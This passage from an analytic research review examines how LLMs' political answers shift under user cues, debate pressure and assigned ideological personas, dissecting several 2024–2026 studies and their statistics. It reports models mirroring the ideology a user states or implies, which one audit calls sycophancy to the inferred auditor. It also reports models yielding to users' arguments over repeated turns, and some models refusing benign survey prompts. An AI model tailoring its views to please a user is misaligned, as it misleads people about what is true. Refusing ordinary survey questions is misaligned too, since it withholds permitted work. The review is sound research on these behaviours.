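A prompt can also convey a political outlook through examples. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would infer an ideology from a few answered questions and apply it to new ones. They started with eight small models (up to 8 billion parameters), along with GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. A later round used only larger or commercial models and added GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

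The questionnaire has 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. The researchers used ChatGPT to expand it from 20 questions that Jan Clifford Lester published in 1996, then checked the new questions by hand. In the main test, the user's message contained four questions on topics such as abortion, gun control and healthcare, each with a left-wing or right-wing answer, followed by a new question. The researchers mixed questions where the left-wing answer was "yes" with questions where it was "no", so that a model could not succeed by copying one word.

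The paper measures movement as the number of "yes" answers after left-wing examples minus the number after right-wing ones. This gives the distance between the two steered positions, but not how far either is from the model's default. The paper charts the shifts without stating figures, and describes them as substantial and mostly economic. Gemma2-2B and the two GPT-5 models moved clearly on both axes. More examples, up to nine, produced more movement.

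Some of this movement looks smaller on a second measure, the average probability of "yes". Gemma2-2B and the GPT-5 models changed many answers, but their average probabilities changed little. Counting only the more probable answer can exaggerate a shift, as it can in the IBM benchmark.

The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" now meant less freedom. A model that had adopted the outlook in the examples should have reversed its answers too. Gemma2-2B and the GPT-5 models kept moving in the expected direction, but most other models moved the wrong way, and further than before. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar questionnaires in training. Alternatively, the examples may have changed how readily a model says "yes" without changing its political position, even though the researchers had balanced the example answers.

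The final round is more reliable because it mixed original and reversed questions, so a tendency to answer "yes" would largely cancel out. It used nine examples and six languages. The GPT-5 models moved on both axes in every language, while most of the others moved little. Llama-3.3-70B barely moved in English.

In the persona study, that same Llama model reached 46% of the Compass. The two studies used different questions and measures, but the contrast shows that a model can respond to one kind of cue and barely respond to another. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model moved clearly in the earlier rounds, which also weakens any simple claim about model size.

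### Loaded words, premises and biographies

Users can also signal their politics through their choice of words and the facts they mention about themselves. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared several such signals. They use the term *ideological mimicry* for a shift toward the position that a signal suggests. They tested seven models with public weights and three commercial ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with questions on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

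The researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale, so two answers can differ by at most four points. For each topic, they labeled one side "pro" and the other "anti". The table shows how far answers to opposed or contrasting cues differed.

| Cue | What changes in the prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Terms such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | 0.74 on average |
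| Premise | An assumption that favors one side or the other | 1.14 on average |
| Stated ideology | The user is liberal or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48, by model |
| Gender | The user is non-binary instead of a man | 0.03 to 0.28, by model |
| Race | The user belongs to another group instead of being White | 0.22 at most |
| Education | The user has more or less than secondary education | 0.14 at most |
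| Age | The user is older or younger than 40 | 0.07 at most |

The wording test is the best evidence of movement without a named ideology, because both versions ask about the same policy. In one pair, a question about British military aid refers to either "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or "Russia's special military operation". Changing only such terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the commercial ones. Part of the effect may be a response to claims made by the terms themselves, such as that the invasion was "unprovoked".

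The larger premise effect is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated separate statements, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers wages. The researchers reversed the scores for statements on the anti side, so a model that agrees with both statements scores 4 on one and 2 on the other. It appears to have moved two points even though its position hasn't changed. Agreement with both sides accounted for 38% of the premise effect among the open models. In the written version, some questions asked how immigration depresses wages. An answer that explains the mechanism counts as a shift even though the question asked for that explanation.

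In the biography test, researchers placed a short self-description before an otherwise unchanged survey question. They built 2,700 biographies by varying ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect in all eight models analyzed. The effects of the other details were small, but they were estimated across liberal, conservative and neutral biographies together, so they do not isolate how a model responds when it has to guess a user's politics from group membership alone.

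These results leave out refusals. The biography analysis excludes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts, even after repeated attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of them on the first attempt. The persona study's design ruled out such refusals, which may make its models look more pliable than they would be in normal use.

### Repeated arguments

Tests that use a single message may understate a user's influence, because people often continue to argue. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) simulated debates in which users pressed four open models over five turns on the 62 Compass statements. The simulated users revealed their politics through the reasons they gave. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while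 a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach.

Adoption here means how often a model accepted or extended the user's argument. Between the first and fifth turns, it rose from 40.3% to 68.4% for progressive positions and from 7.3% to 26.7% for conservative ones. Adoption also depended on the user's outlook, even when the position stayed the same. By the last turn, models adopted arguments for conservative positions 37.0% of the time when the reasons were left-wing and 10.8% when the reasons were radical right.

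A model can adopt a user's argument without changing sides, so the researchers also counted how often a model that began on the opposite side moved to the user's. After adjustment for other differences, models switched sides 9.4 percentage points more often with left-wing users than with right-wing ones. But the users' arguments also differed, and a model may reject a radical-right reason because of its content, regardless of what it infers about the user.

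### Do user cues move models less than assigned personas?

Giving a model the same description once as its own persona and once as the user's biography would show whether user cues have a weaker effect than personas, but none of these studies does this. In the closest comparison within one study, Bianchi and colleagues found that system prompts assigning a left-wing or right-wing role had little effect on most models, while four worked answers in the user's message had more. This does not suggest that user cues are weaker, but worked answers also show the model how to respond, unlike a remark about the user's views.

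To make the studies comparable, the gaps below are given as shares of each scale. When Bernardelle and colleagues added opposed ideological labels to their personas, the gap between the two labels was 28% to 37% of the economic axis and 44% to 46% of the social axis for the three large models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found gaps of 15% to 37% of their scale between users who called themselves liberal and those who called themselves conservative. Assigned personas appear to have a somewhat stronger effect here, but their labels were also more extreme, pairing "right leaning" with "authoritarian" and "left leaning" with "libertarian".

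Background details about either the model's persona or the user make less difference than a stated political view. Personas are on average 4% to 8% of an axis length from their mean, and the largest effect of a user's race, gender, age or education is 7% of the scale. These figures measure different things on different questions, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that stating a political view makes much more difference than whether the description applies to the model or to the user.

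## Do strong ideological instructions carry models to the extremes?

If a stated political view moves a model more than a biography does, a full political creed should move it even further. Bućan and colleagues tested this in their July 2026 audit, using system prompts that describe at length what the model believes. On average, the most radical prompts moved seven commercial models close to either end of the economic axis and close to the authoritarian end of the government axis. The models stayed further from the ends of the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition.

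### Twelve personas, seven models

The researchers queried GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 0905 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview in May 2026. Five of the seven came out in 2025, so many were already ageing.

Each persona leans in one of four directions: economic left, economic right, social libertarian or social authoritarian. It takes a side on either economics or social order, but not both. Each direction has a moderate, a middle and a hardline version. The Revolutionary Economic Leftist, for example, treats all wealth as structural theft and collective ownership as the only moral basis for production. The Hardline Social Authoritarian sees human nature as "dangerous, sinful, and weak".

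Scores run from 0 to 100, and high scores mean left, liberty or progress. The models' average economic score was about 92 under the hardline left persona and about 11 under the hardline right persona. The hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average government score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. The hardline libertarian persona raised it to about 85. On the society axis, the same two personas left the models 17 and 27 points short of the poles.

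Refusals barely limited these movements. After one retry, only ten of the 63,700 answers were still missing, and six of those were refusals. However, the instructions were to answer with a single label, which may have made refusals less likely.

### What the variance shares mean

To compare the effect of the prompt with the effect of the model, the researchers split the variation in scores into parts:

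score = overall average + prompt effect + model effect + interaction + remainder

The prompt effect is how far a persona moves the models on average. The model effect is how far one model's average over all 13 conditions differs from the other models' averages. The interaction is how much a persona's effect varies between models, and the remainder is variation between repeats. Each part's share is its sum of squared deviations divided by the total.

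| Axis | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | about 1% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | about 1% |
| Government | 95.6% | under 3% | not given | not given |
| Diplomatic | 91.8% | under 3% | not given | not given |

The remainder in this table is 100% minus the other three shares. It is small partly because a score sums many answers, so random differences between them tend to cancel. Debevc and colleagues calculate that completely random answers to the similar Political Compass Test would give economic scores with a variance of 3.91. This is a standard deviation of only about 2 points on a 20-point axis.

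Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt share is large partly because they wrote personas to span the ideological space, and that milder personas would have made it smaller. They argue that the design does not explain the small model share, because a model with rigid safeguards would have stayed in place and raised that share.

An invented example shows why that argument is too strong. Model A follows both of two opposed personas, and model B ignores them.

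| | Left persona | Right persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Although model B never moves, the model share is only 3%, while the prompt and the interaction account for about 48% each. The model share is low because it compares the models' averages over all prompts, and with balanced personas, movements toward opposite poles largely cancel out in those averages.

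The interaction between model and persona is better evidence that all seven models responded. It would have been large if some models had followed the personas and others had ignored them, but it was only 8.4% on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis. That was still three to seven times the share for model alone, so the models differed more in how they responded to particular personas than in their average positions.

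### Why an earlier audit found the opposite

In a similar analysis, Sakhawat and colleagues found that model identity explained 98.1% of the variance on the economic axis of 8values, while the prompt explained 0.4%. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, model identity explained 96.9% and the prompt 0.5%.

The two results are compatible because the studies varied their prompts in very different ways. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten lead-ins with the same meaning, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". No prompt contained a persona. Bućan and colleagues describe this as fixing the persona and varying the wording of the instrument, which is slightly imprecise because only the lead-ins changed, not the statements.

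Lead-ins that mean the same thing give no reason for a model's political scores to change. On the Compass economic axis, each model's score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points across lead-ins, while scores across models ranged from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Differences between models therefore dominate the total variation. Their share was clearly lower only on the authority axis of SapplyValues, a third political questionnaire, where model identity explained 73% of the variation and the choice of lead-in explained 1%.

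In the main part of the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, the default economic scores of the 26 models on 8values ranged from 48 for Grok 4 to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a spread of 28 points. In the later audit, the average score of seven models differed by about 81 points between the hardline left and right personas, on the same kind of scale. Switching models can therefore change the default score substantially, but a strong system prompt can change the score by almost three times the widest gap between defaults.

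### Which models moved most

Bućan and colleagues use *dispersion* for a model's average displacement from its default over the twelve personas. In the study of 200,000 biographies, the same word meant distance from the average persona position, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Here each displacement combines two axes:

displacement = √(economic change² + society change²)

| Model | Developer | Dispersion |
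|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | Alibaba | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | DeepSeek | 24.0 |

Unequal headroom distorts this average less than it distorts a steerability index for one direction, because the personas come in opposed pairs and a short distance to one pole largely offsets a long distance to the other. A model that starts at 70 on an axis has 30 points of headroom one way and 70 the other, for an average of 50, which is the same average as for a model that starts at 50.

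The average, however, combines mild and radical prompts. DeepSeek moved 24.0 points on average across all twelve personas but 37.8 under the four hardline ones, which implies an average of only about 17 under the other eight. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how far the model can move under strong instructions.

The same mixture makes the uncertainty intervals wide. The researchers calculated them by *bootstrapping*. They repeatedly drew twelve displacements at random from a model's own twelve, allowing repeats, and recorded the average each time. The average was higher when a draw included more hardline personas. The 95% intervals for neighbouring models overlap substantially, so the order in the table is uncertain. Bućan and colleagues therefore divide the models into a high group of the first three, which averages 32.7 points, and a low group of the other four, which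 averages 27.1.

Even this grouping is fragile. The researchers draw the line between GPT-5 and Claude, which are 2.2 points apart, but Grok and Gemini are 2.3 points apart, and Gemini and DeepSeek 2.5. The researchers also report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference between the groups. But they chose the groups after seeing the results, and the test gives the same p-value for any seven different numbers split into the top three and the bottom four. They call the result descriptive, and it adds nothing to the ranking. In two smaller pilots with other personas, Grok was among the models with the wider range.

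Overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equally movable. All seven models received the same personas, so much of each interval's width reflects differences between personas that affect every model. Comparing two models persona by persona would remove that shared variation and give a more precise test.

The contrast between the top and bottom of the table has better support. Kimi and Qwen have the two highest dispersions on each of the four axes. DeepSeek and Gemini have the two lowest on three of them. On the economic axis, DeepSeek is also lowest, but Gemini is third, with an average movement of 22.1 points, compared with 12.3 on the society axis. A single figure for Gemini would hide that difference. Economic and society dispersion had a correlation of 0.54, but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

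### Which axes moved

Results differ between axes partly because of what the personas are about. The libertarian and authoritarian personas mainly concern state power, so they address the government axis more directly than the society axis. Bućan and colleagues still use economics and society for their main map because earlier audits did, which probably understates how strongly the prompts worked. The hardline authoritarian persona brought the average model within about 6 points of the pole on government, but only within 17 on society.

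The diplomatic axis, from world to nation, moved much less than the other three. On every chart that includes it, the models' positions cluster near the middle. This is weak evidence that models resist being moved on this axis, because none of the four directions is about foreign policy. A hardline capitalist could be a nationalist or favour open borders, and the instructions don't specify which. Researchers would need personas that take a side on this axis to find out how far models can move along it.

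The prompt still explains 91.8% of the variance on the diplomatic axis, a larger share than on the economic one. This share can be high even when positions differ by only a few points, as long as the persona accounts for nearly all of the difference. Determining whether a model reached a pole therefore requires looking at the positions themselves, not the variance shares.

### When a more radical prompt moves a model less

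Making a left-wing persona more radical often failed to move models further left on economics. Five of the seven models (Gemini, Kimi, GPT-5, Qwen and Grok) scored less far left on that axis under the most radical left persona than under the middle one. Only Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok also moved less on the two-axis measure of displacement. Kimi and Qwen kept moving on the society axis, so their total displacement still grew.

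The drop occurred near the end of the scale. The seven models averaged about 92 under the most radical left persona, and no score can exceed 100, so the five models that dropped can have fallen by at most about 11 points on average. A levelling-off is easier to defend than a true reversal. If both personas had the same effect and only chance separated them, five or more of seven independent models would score lower on the radical one about 23% of the time. Bućan and colleagues found that the results of statistical tests depended on whether the unit was the model, the run or the answer, so they treat the counts as descriptive. A levelling-off would still be saturation, because the stronger prompt would have moved the models no further.

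One possible cause is a limit acquired in training. Developers may have trained the models to avoid extreme statements, or the models may have learned only a certain range of left-wing positions. Bućan and colleagues cite research that found political ideology represented along roughly straight directions in a model's internal signals. Pushing a signal beyond the range seen in training might have little further effect, or even the opposite effect. But the audit observed only the models' answers, which are not enough to distinguish such a limit from other causes.

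The wording of the prompts could also explain the drop, since each persona has only one version. The middle persona may happen to mention policies that appear in the questionnaire, while the radical one focuses more on theft and revolution and leaves the model to infer what that implies for a particular tax or regulation. Testing several paraphrases at each intensity would show whether the radical position or the particular wording causes the drop.

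A third possibility is that the questionnaire cannot measure positions beyond a certain point. The audit leaves this open but gives no example. In a hypothetical case, a social democrat would strongly agree that governments should tax the rich more heavily to pay for public services. A revolutionary might disagree because taxation leaves private ownership intact and only makes capitalism more bearable. The scoring would count that answer as a move to the right, although the persona is further left. If 20 statements had equal weight on the economic axis, one change from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the score by 5 points. A couple of such changes could produce the whole drop.

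This possibility weakens one of the audit's arguments. Bućan and colleagues say that saturation is evidence against pure sycophancy, because a model that went along with whatever the prompt's writer seemed to want should become more extreme whenever the prompt does. But a perfectly compliant model that played the revolutionary well might reject reformist statements and lose points for it.

Hedging is a less likely explanation, because the share of neutral answers fell from 37.9% at baseline to 1.9% under the most radical left persona and to below 1% under the hardline authoritarian and libertarian ones. However, the neutral rate does not capture cases where a model softens its position by choosing "agree" over "strongly agree".

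The researchers have released all the individual answers, which could distinguish some of these explanations. If the drop comes from a few statements about taxes, regulation or welfare, the questionnaire probably caused it. If models became slightly less emphatic on nearly every economic statement, a trained limit or a weaker prompt would be more plausible.

### Do the seven models change the same answers?

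Two models can move the same distance overall by changing different answers. To check for this, Bućan and colleagues took each model's average answer to each of 70 statements under each hardline persona and subtracted its average baseline answer. They then calculated a *rank correlation* between the shifts of every pair of models, which is 1 when the shifts fall in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

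The average correlation was 0.81 for the hardline right persona, 0.79 for the authoritarian, 0.73 for the left and 0.66 for the libertarian. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the statements. When the researchers shuffled each model's shifts among the statements 2,000 times, the average correlation rarely exceeded 0.05.

The shuffling test rules out coincidence, but any group of test-takers who understood the persona would agree more than shuffled answers do, because shuffling breaks the connection between a statement and its answer. An authoritarian creed, for example, has fairly clear implications for statements about surveillance or obedience. The models also start from similar defaults, so a persona that prescribes similar answers will produce similar shifts. A better comparison would be people playing the same personas,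 which would show how much agreement comes from reading the text correctly.

Agreement between models also grew with intensity. At moderate strength, the average correlations were 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the direction, and they rose at every step. For the authoritarian personas, they went from 0.46 to 0.77 to 0.79. Bućan and colleagues note that models with similar learned ranges should converge in this way, but a simpler mechanism would also produce this result. Moderate personas cause smaller shifts and are more open to interpretation, so random variation and differences in interpretation affect the order more. A hardline persona pushes many answers to one end of the scale, which leaves less room for disagreement.

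The researchers mention several possible causes of the similarity between models, including competent instruction-following, overlapping training text, similar preferences among the people who rate models' answers, and *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's output. Their data cannot separate these causes. The similarity suggests that moving a persona prompt from one of these models to another would change roughly the same answers.

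### Does prompt length or randomness explain the movement?

The hardline personas are slightly longer than the moderate ones, so length could account for some of their effect. To test this, the researchers gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content, the Reflective Inquirer. It moved the model 3.9 points from its baseline, about a tenth of the 37.8-point average for the four hardline personas, so a long system prompt alone does little. The test does not show whether the same political creed would move a model further at 250 words than at 70.

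A second check used a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At 0.1, which allows very little randomness, the hardline authoritarian persona moved DeepSeek 41.2 points, compared with 45.8 at the main audit's 0.7. The direction of movement stayed the same on all four axes, so random sampling did not create the effect.

Both checks cover only DeepSeek, the model with the lowest dispersion, and the temperature check consists of two runs under one persona. A neutral persona might have a larger effect on a more movable model, such as Kimi. Still, prompt length could explain much of the other models' movement only if a neutral prompt affected them several times as much as it affected DeepSeek.

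### Do short labels work as well?

The large movements in the audit seem to conflict with the tests by Bianchi and colleagues, where system prompts had a weak effect. Some of those prompts were a single sentence, such as an instruction to behave as a person with a left ideology. GPT-4.1 was among the models that changed few answers, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemma2-2B moved clearly on both axes, which fits the wide range the later audit found for GPT-5.

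A second experiment suggests that lack of detail doesn't explain the weak effect. The researchers added explicit left-wing or right-wing positions on nine topics, including immigration, gun control and healthcare, and most models still moved little. These prompts stated convictions outright, as the audit's personas do.

The choice of models and questions may matter more. Most of the models in those two experiments were small, whereas the audit used large commercial services. The questionnaire was also about freedom, and left-wing and right-wing creeds don't always imply opposite answers on that subject. One question is whether all voluntary sports should be legal, no matter how violent. A model could play either role convincingly and give the same answer. The audit's personas relate much more directly to its economic and government axes, so a model that follows them is more likely to get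 a different score.

The short labels that Bernardelle and colleagues added to biographies opened a gap of at most 37% of the economic axis in the three large models, compared with about 81% for the audit's hardline personas. The comparison is rough because the models and questionnaires differ, but a long, uncompromising persona description seems to produce a much wider range than a short label.

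### Evidence from newer models

The audit's figures may not hold for models released since May 2026, because developers can change how each new version responds to political instructions. The biography test that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues published in September 2026 covered two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but it used a much weaker cue. Its prompt described the user and did not ask the model to adopt any view.

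The two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, still adapt to a stated ideology, but less than the open models do. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 15% of the scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 17% for GPT-6 Luna, and 21% to 37% for the open models.

A model that responds little to a user's politics may still respond strongly to a persona. A developer could train it to give liberal and conservative users the same answer but still play a hardliner when instructed to in the system prompt. The two models also differed in their sensitivity to wording. When one side's preferred terms were replaced with the other side's, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

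Refusals may also limit newer models more than the seven in the audit. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first declined more than a sixth of the biography prompts, while refusals were almost absent from the May data. The tasks differed, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic's models have become more reluctant. But a repeat of the audit would have to report both how often a model refuses a persona and how far it moves when it accepts one.

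## Is it easier to move a model to the right than to the left?

Several studies report that language models respond more strongly to right-wing and authoritarian cues than to left-wing and libertarian ones. Most models start left of centre, however, so their larger shift to the right may only reflect the longer distance. In Bućan and colleagues' May 2026 audit of seven commercial models, starting positions account for the whole difference on economics and a little over half of the difference on state authority.

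### Where the claim comes from

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model took the Political Compass Test as 200,000 synthetic personas, first with plain descriptions and then with "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" added to each one. The researchers chose these labels because they name opposite corners of the Compass. They defined the shift as the average position with the label minus the average without it, so it is measured from the persona average, not the model's own default.

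The right-authoritarian label moved all four models as intended, by 1.2 to 2.3 points on the 20-point economic axis and 1.1 to 3.2 points on the social axis. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral and Zephyr about two points to the economic left, further than the right-authoritarian label had moved them to the right. But it hardly moved Llama and Qwen on the economic axis, and it moved them 0.68 and 0.47 points toward the authoritarian pole on the social axis. The finding that models respond less to left-libertarian labels therefore comes from two of the four models, Llama and Qwen.

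Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models already leaned left-libertarian, so the label could not move them much further. They also suggest that left-libertarian text is more common in the training data. It isn't clear why that would weaken the response to the label, since a model trained on more text of one kind should be better at producing it.

### Seven models, two labels

In their larger study, Bernardelle and colleagues tested the same four models and three more with 70 or 72 billion parameters. This time the labels were "right leaning authoritarian" and "left leaning libertarian", so a farmer became "a left leaning libertarian farmer". The table gives the average shifts in Compass points, with positive numbers for shifts toward right or authoritarian and negative numbers for shifts toward left or libertarian.

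| Model | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
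| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label again moved every model as intended on both axes, and moved the three large models about a third of the way across the social axis. The left-libertarian label also moved the large models as intended, but much less. It made all four small models more libertarian on the social axis, but moved three of them to the economic right. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right when told it was left-leaning than when told it was right-leaning.

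The right-authoritarian label produced the larger shift in 13 of the 14 comparisons between labels. An early version of the paper listed this asymmetry among its consistent patterns, but the current version calls it "not universal". A small trial of GPT-5.1 with 100 personas also showed a larger shift under the right-authoritarian label, though Bernardelle and colleagues treat that trial as exploratory.

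The two papers disagree about the small models. These are the economic shifts that each paper gives for the left-libertarian label:

| Model | 2024 paper | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr-7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four shifts changed sign, although two of the earlier ones were close to zero. For the larger study, the researchers had another model translate or reformat about 5% of the persona descriptions. This cannot explain the change, because those personas would each have had to move more than 50 points on a 20-point axis to move Mistral's average by 2.86 points. The label's wording or the way the software collected answers may have mattered more. Small models' economic response to this label is too unstable to support a general claim about direction.

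With 200,000 personas, even Llama's shift of 0.16 points in the 2024 paper has a p-value below 0.001, so the significance tests don't help compare the sizes of the shifts. Cohen's *d*, the effect size used in both papers, is more useful. It divides the shift by the spread of the positions, which changes the size of the asymmetry. On the social axis, Llama-3.1-70B moved 3.8 times as far under the right-authoritarian label as under the left-libertarian one, measured in points, but only 2.5 times as far measured by *d*.

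### Distance travelled and distance left

Bućan and colleagues argue that such results may reflect where models start more than how readily they follow instructions. For the hardline personas in their audit, they report displacement (how far a model moved from its default) and distance to target (how far it still was from the pole). The figures below are averages over the seven models on scales from 0 to 100.

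| Hardline persona | Displacement | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

On economics, the models moved further under the right-wing persona, but they ended closer to the left pole under the left-wing persona than to the right pole under the right-wing one.

A model that starts left of center can move further right than left even if it follows both instructions equally well. Suppose a model starts at 60 on an economic axis where 100 is the left pole and 0 the right. It has 40 points of room to move left and 60 to move right. If it stops 10 points short of the pole each time, it moves 30 points left and 50 points right, so its shift to the right is two thirds larger. Six of the seven models in the audit start on the left half of this axis, and the exception is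 Grok 4.3, at 45.8.

The published displacements combine movement on the economic and society axes, while the distances to target use only one axis. Some of the 51.97 points may therefore be movement on the society axis, which brought the models no closer to the economic right. Movement on one axis can't exceed the combined displacement, so given where the models ended, their average economic default must have been between about 54 and 63. For any starting point in that range, the right-wing persona moved the models 79% to 82% of the distance available to them, and the left-wing persona moved them 79% to 83%. On economics, the audit provides no evidence that models follow right-wing instructions more fully than left-wing ones.

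The same reasoning might explain the large models' results in the persona study, but only if their personas started far from the centre. The two labels would use equal shares of their headroom only if the average persona started between about −5 and −7 on both Compass axes. If Llama-3.1-70B's personas instead averaged −3 on economics, the right-authoritarian label would have used 36% of its headroom and the left-libertarian label 15%. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to determine whether the asymmetry is real.

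An early version of Bernardelle and colleagues' paper offers other, ambiguous evidence for a ceiling. Under the left-libertarian label, Llama-3.1-70B's personas bunched together, and their average distance from the group's centre fell from 1.45 points to 0.74. A ceiling could cause this, because positions bunch up near the end of a scale, but so could a label that overrides the biographies, which would pull personas together anywhere on the map. Qwen2.5-7B's personas also drew closer together under this label, even though they moved right, away from the supposed ceiling.

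### What the starting positions cannot explain

Starting near the left pole can limit how far a model moves left, but it doesn't explain why the small models moved right under a left-wing label. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test statistic is close to its maximum, so almost every persona moved right.

The word "libertarian" may be responsible. In American usage, it usually means someone who wants free markets as well as personal freedom. A small model that gave this word more weight than "left leaning" would become more libertarian on the social axis and more market-friendly on the economic one, as three of the four did. The label may also set a target position rather than a direction to move in. If a model associates "left leaning libertarian" with a position of −2 and its personas average −4, following the label means moving right. Neither explanation involves resistance to left-wing views.

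The study always used "right leaning" and "authoritarian" together. Testing them separately would help to distinguish these explanations and would show which term caused the large shifts under the opposite label. Debevc and colleagues tried personas for all four quadrants on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The authoritarian-left persona failed to move most of them toward the authoritarian pole, so authoritarian cues don't readily move models in every combination.

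On the audit's society axis, the authoritarian persona moved the models almost twice as far as the libertarian one did and left them 10 points closer to its pole. All seven models started on the progressive half of the axis, which explains why they moved farther toward tradition but not why they ended closer to that pole. The average default was between 50 and about 66, so the authoritarian persona moved the models at least 66% of the way to its pole, and the libertarian persona at most 45% of the way to its own.

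Part of this gap probably exists because the personas are mainly about state authority, not tradition. The hardline authoritarian persona treats order as sacred, which implies traditional answers to many questions. The radical libertarian persona wants the state to leave people alone, which is compatible with a religious or traditional life.

The government axis, from liberty to authority, is a fairer check. From an average default of about 56, the authoritarian persona moved the models 49.9 points toward authority, and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points toward liberty. About 12 points of the 20.6-point difference are because the models started further from the authority pole than from the liberty pole. The other 9 or so are because the libertarian persona left the models further from the liberty pole than the authoritarian persona left them from the authority pole.

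Bućan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how far the models moved, not in whether they complied, since every persona moved them in the expected direction. The models therefore didn't ignore libertarian instructions, but this doesn't show that they followed both kinds equally fully. The authoritarian persona moved them about 89% of the room available in its direction, and the libertarian persona about 67%.

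The remaining gap does not prove that models resist libertarian views, because each persona has only one wording and the radical libertarian text may not be as forceful as the hardline authoritarian one. The short labels have the same weakness, since "authoritarian" is arguably a more extreme description than "libertarian". Refusals probably don't explain the gap, at least for DeepSeek. When explicitly allowed to refuse, it declined 1 of 140 questions under the authoritarian persona and 4 of 280 under the libertarian and left-wing personas combined.

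### Does the user's politics have the same effect?

The largest reported asymmetry comes from a test that varied the user's stated identity and gave the model no persona. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested six models on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Others identified the user as a progressive Democrat or gave no identity.

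When no user was described, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The progressive cue raised that share to 85% to 93%, and the conservative cue lowered it to 14% to 43%. The researchers conclude that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, based on the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. Another analysis of the same answers gives a ratio of about 13, and the raw percentages give a ratio of roughly 3. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges, each cue moved the share about three fifths of the way to its limit of 100% or 0%, which would leave almost no asymmetry.

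The researchers also attribute the asymmetry to the models' starting positions. Models that leaned further left at baseline moved more to the right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80) and less to the left under the progressive one (−0.79). With only six models, neither correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level. The first is also partly built into the calculation, because if all the models gave a conservative user identical answers, those that started further left would show larger shifts.

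The models in that study may have treated users as left-leaning even when no user was described, which complicates the idea of a default. When asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no user described, 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. If a model already treats an unidentified user as left-leaning, a progressive cue adds little information, while a conservative cue contradicts that. This would produce an asymmetry even without a ceiling on how far left the answers can move. However, a model's account of what a user wants may not reflect what determines its answers.

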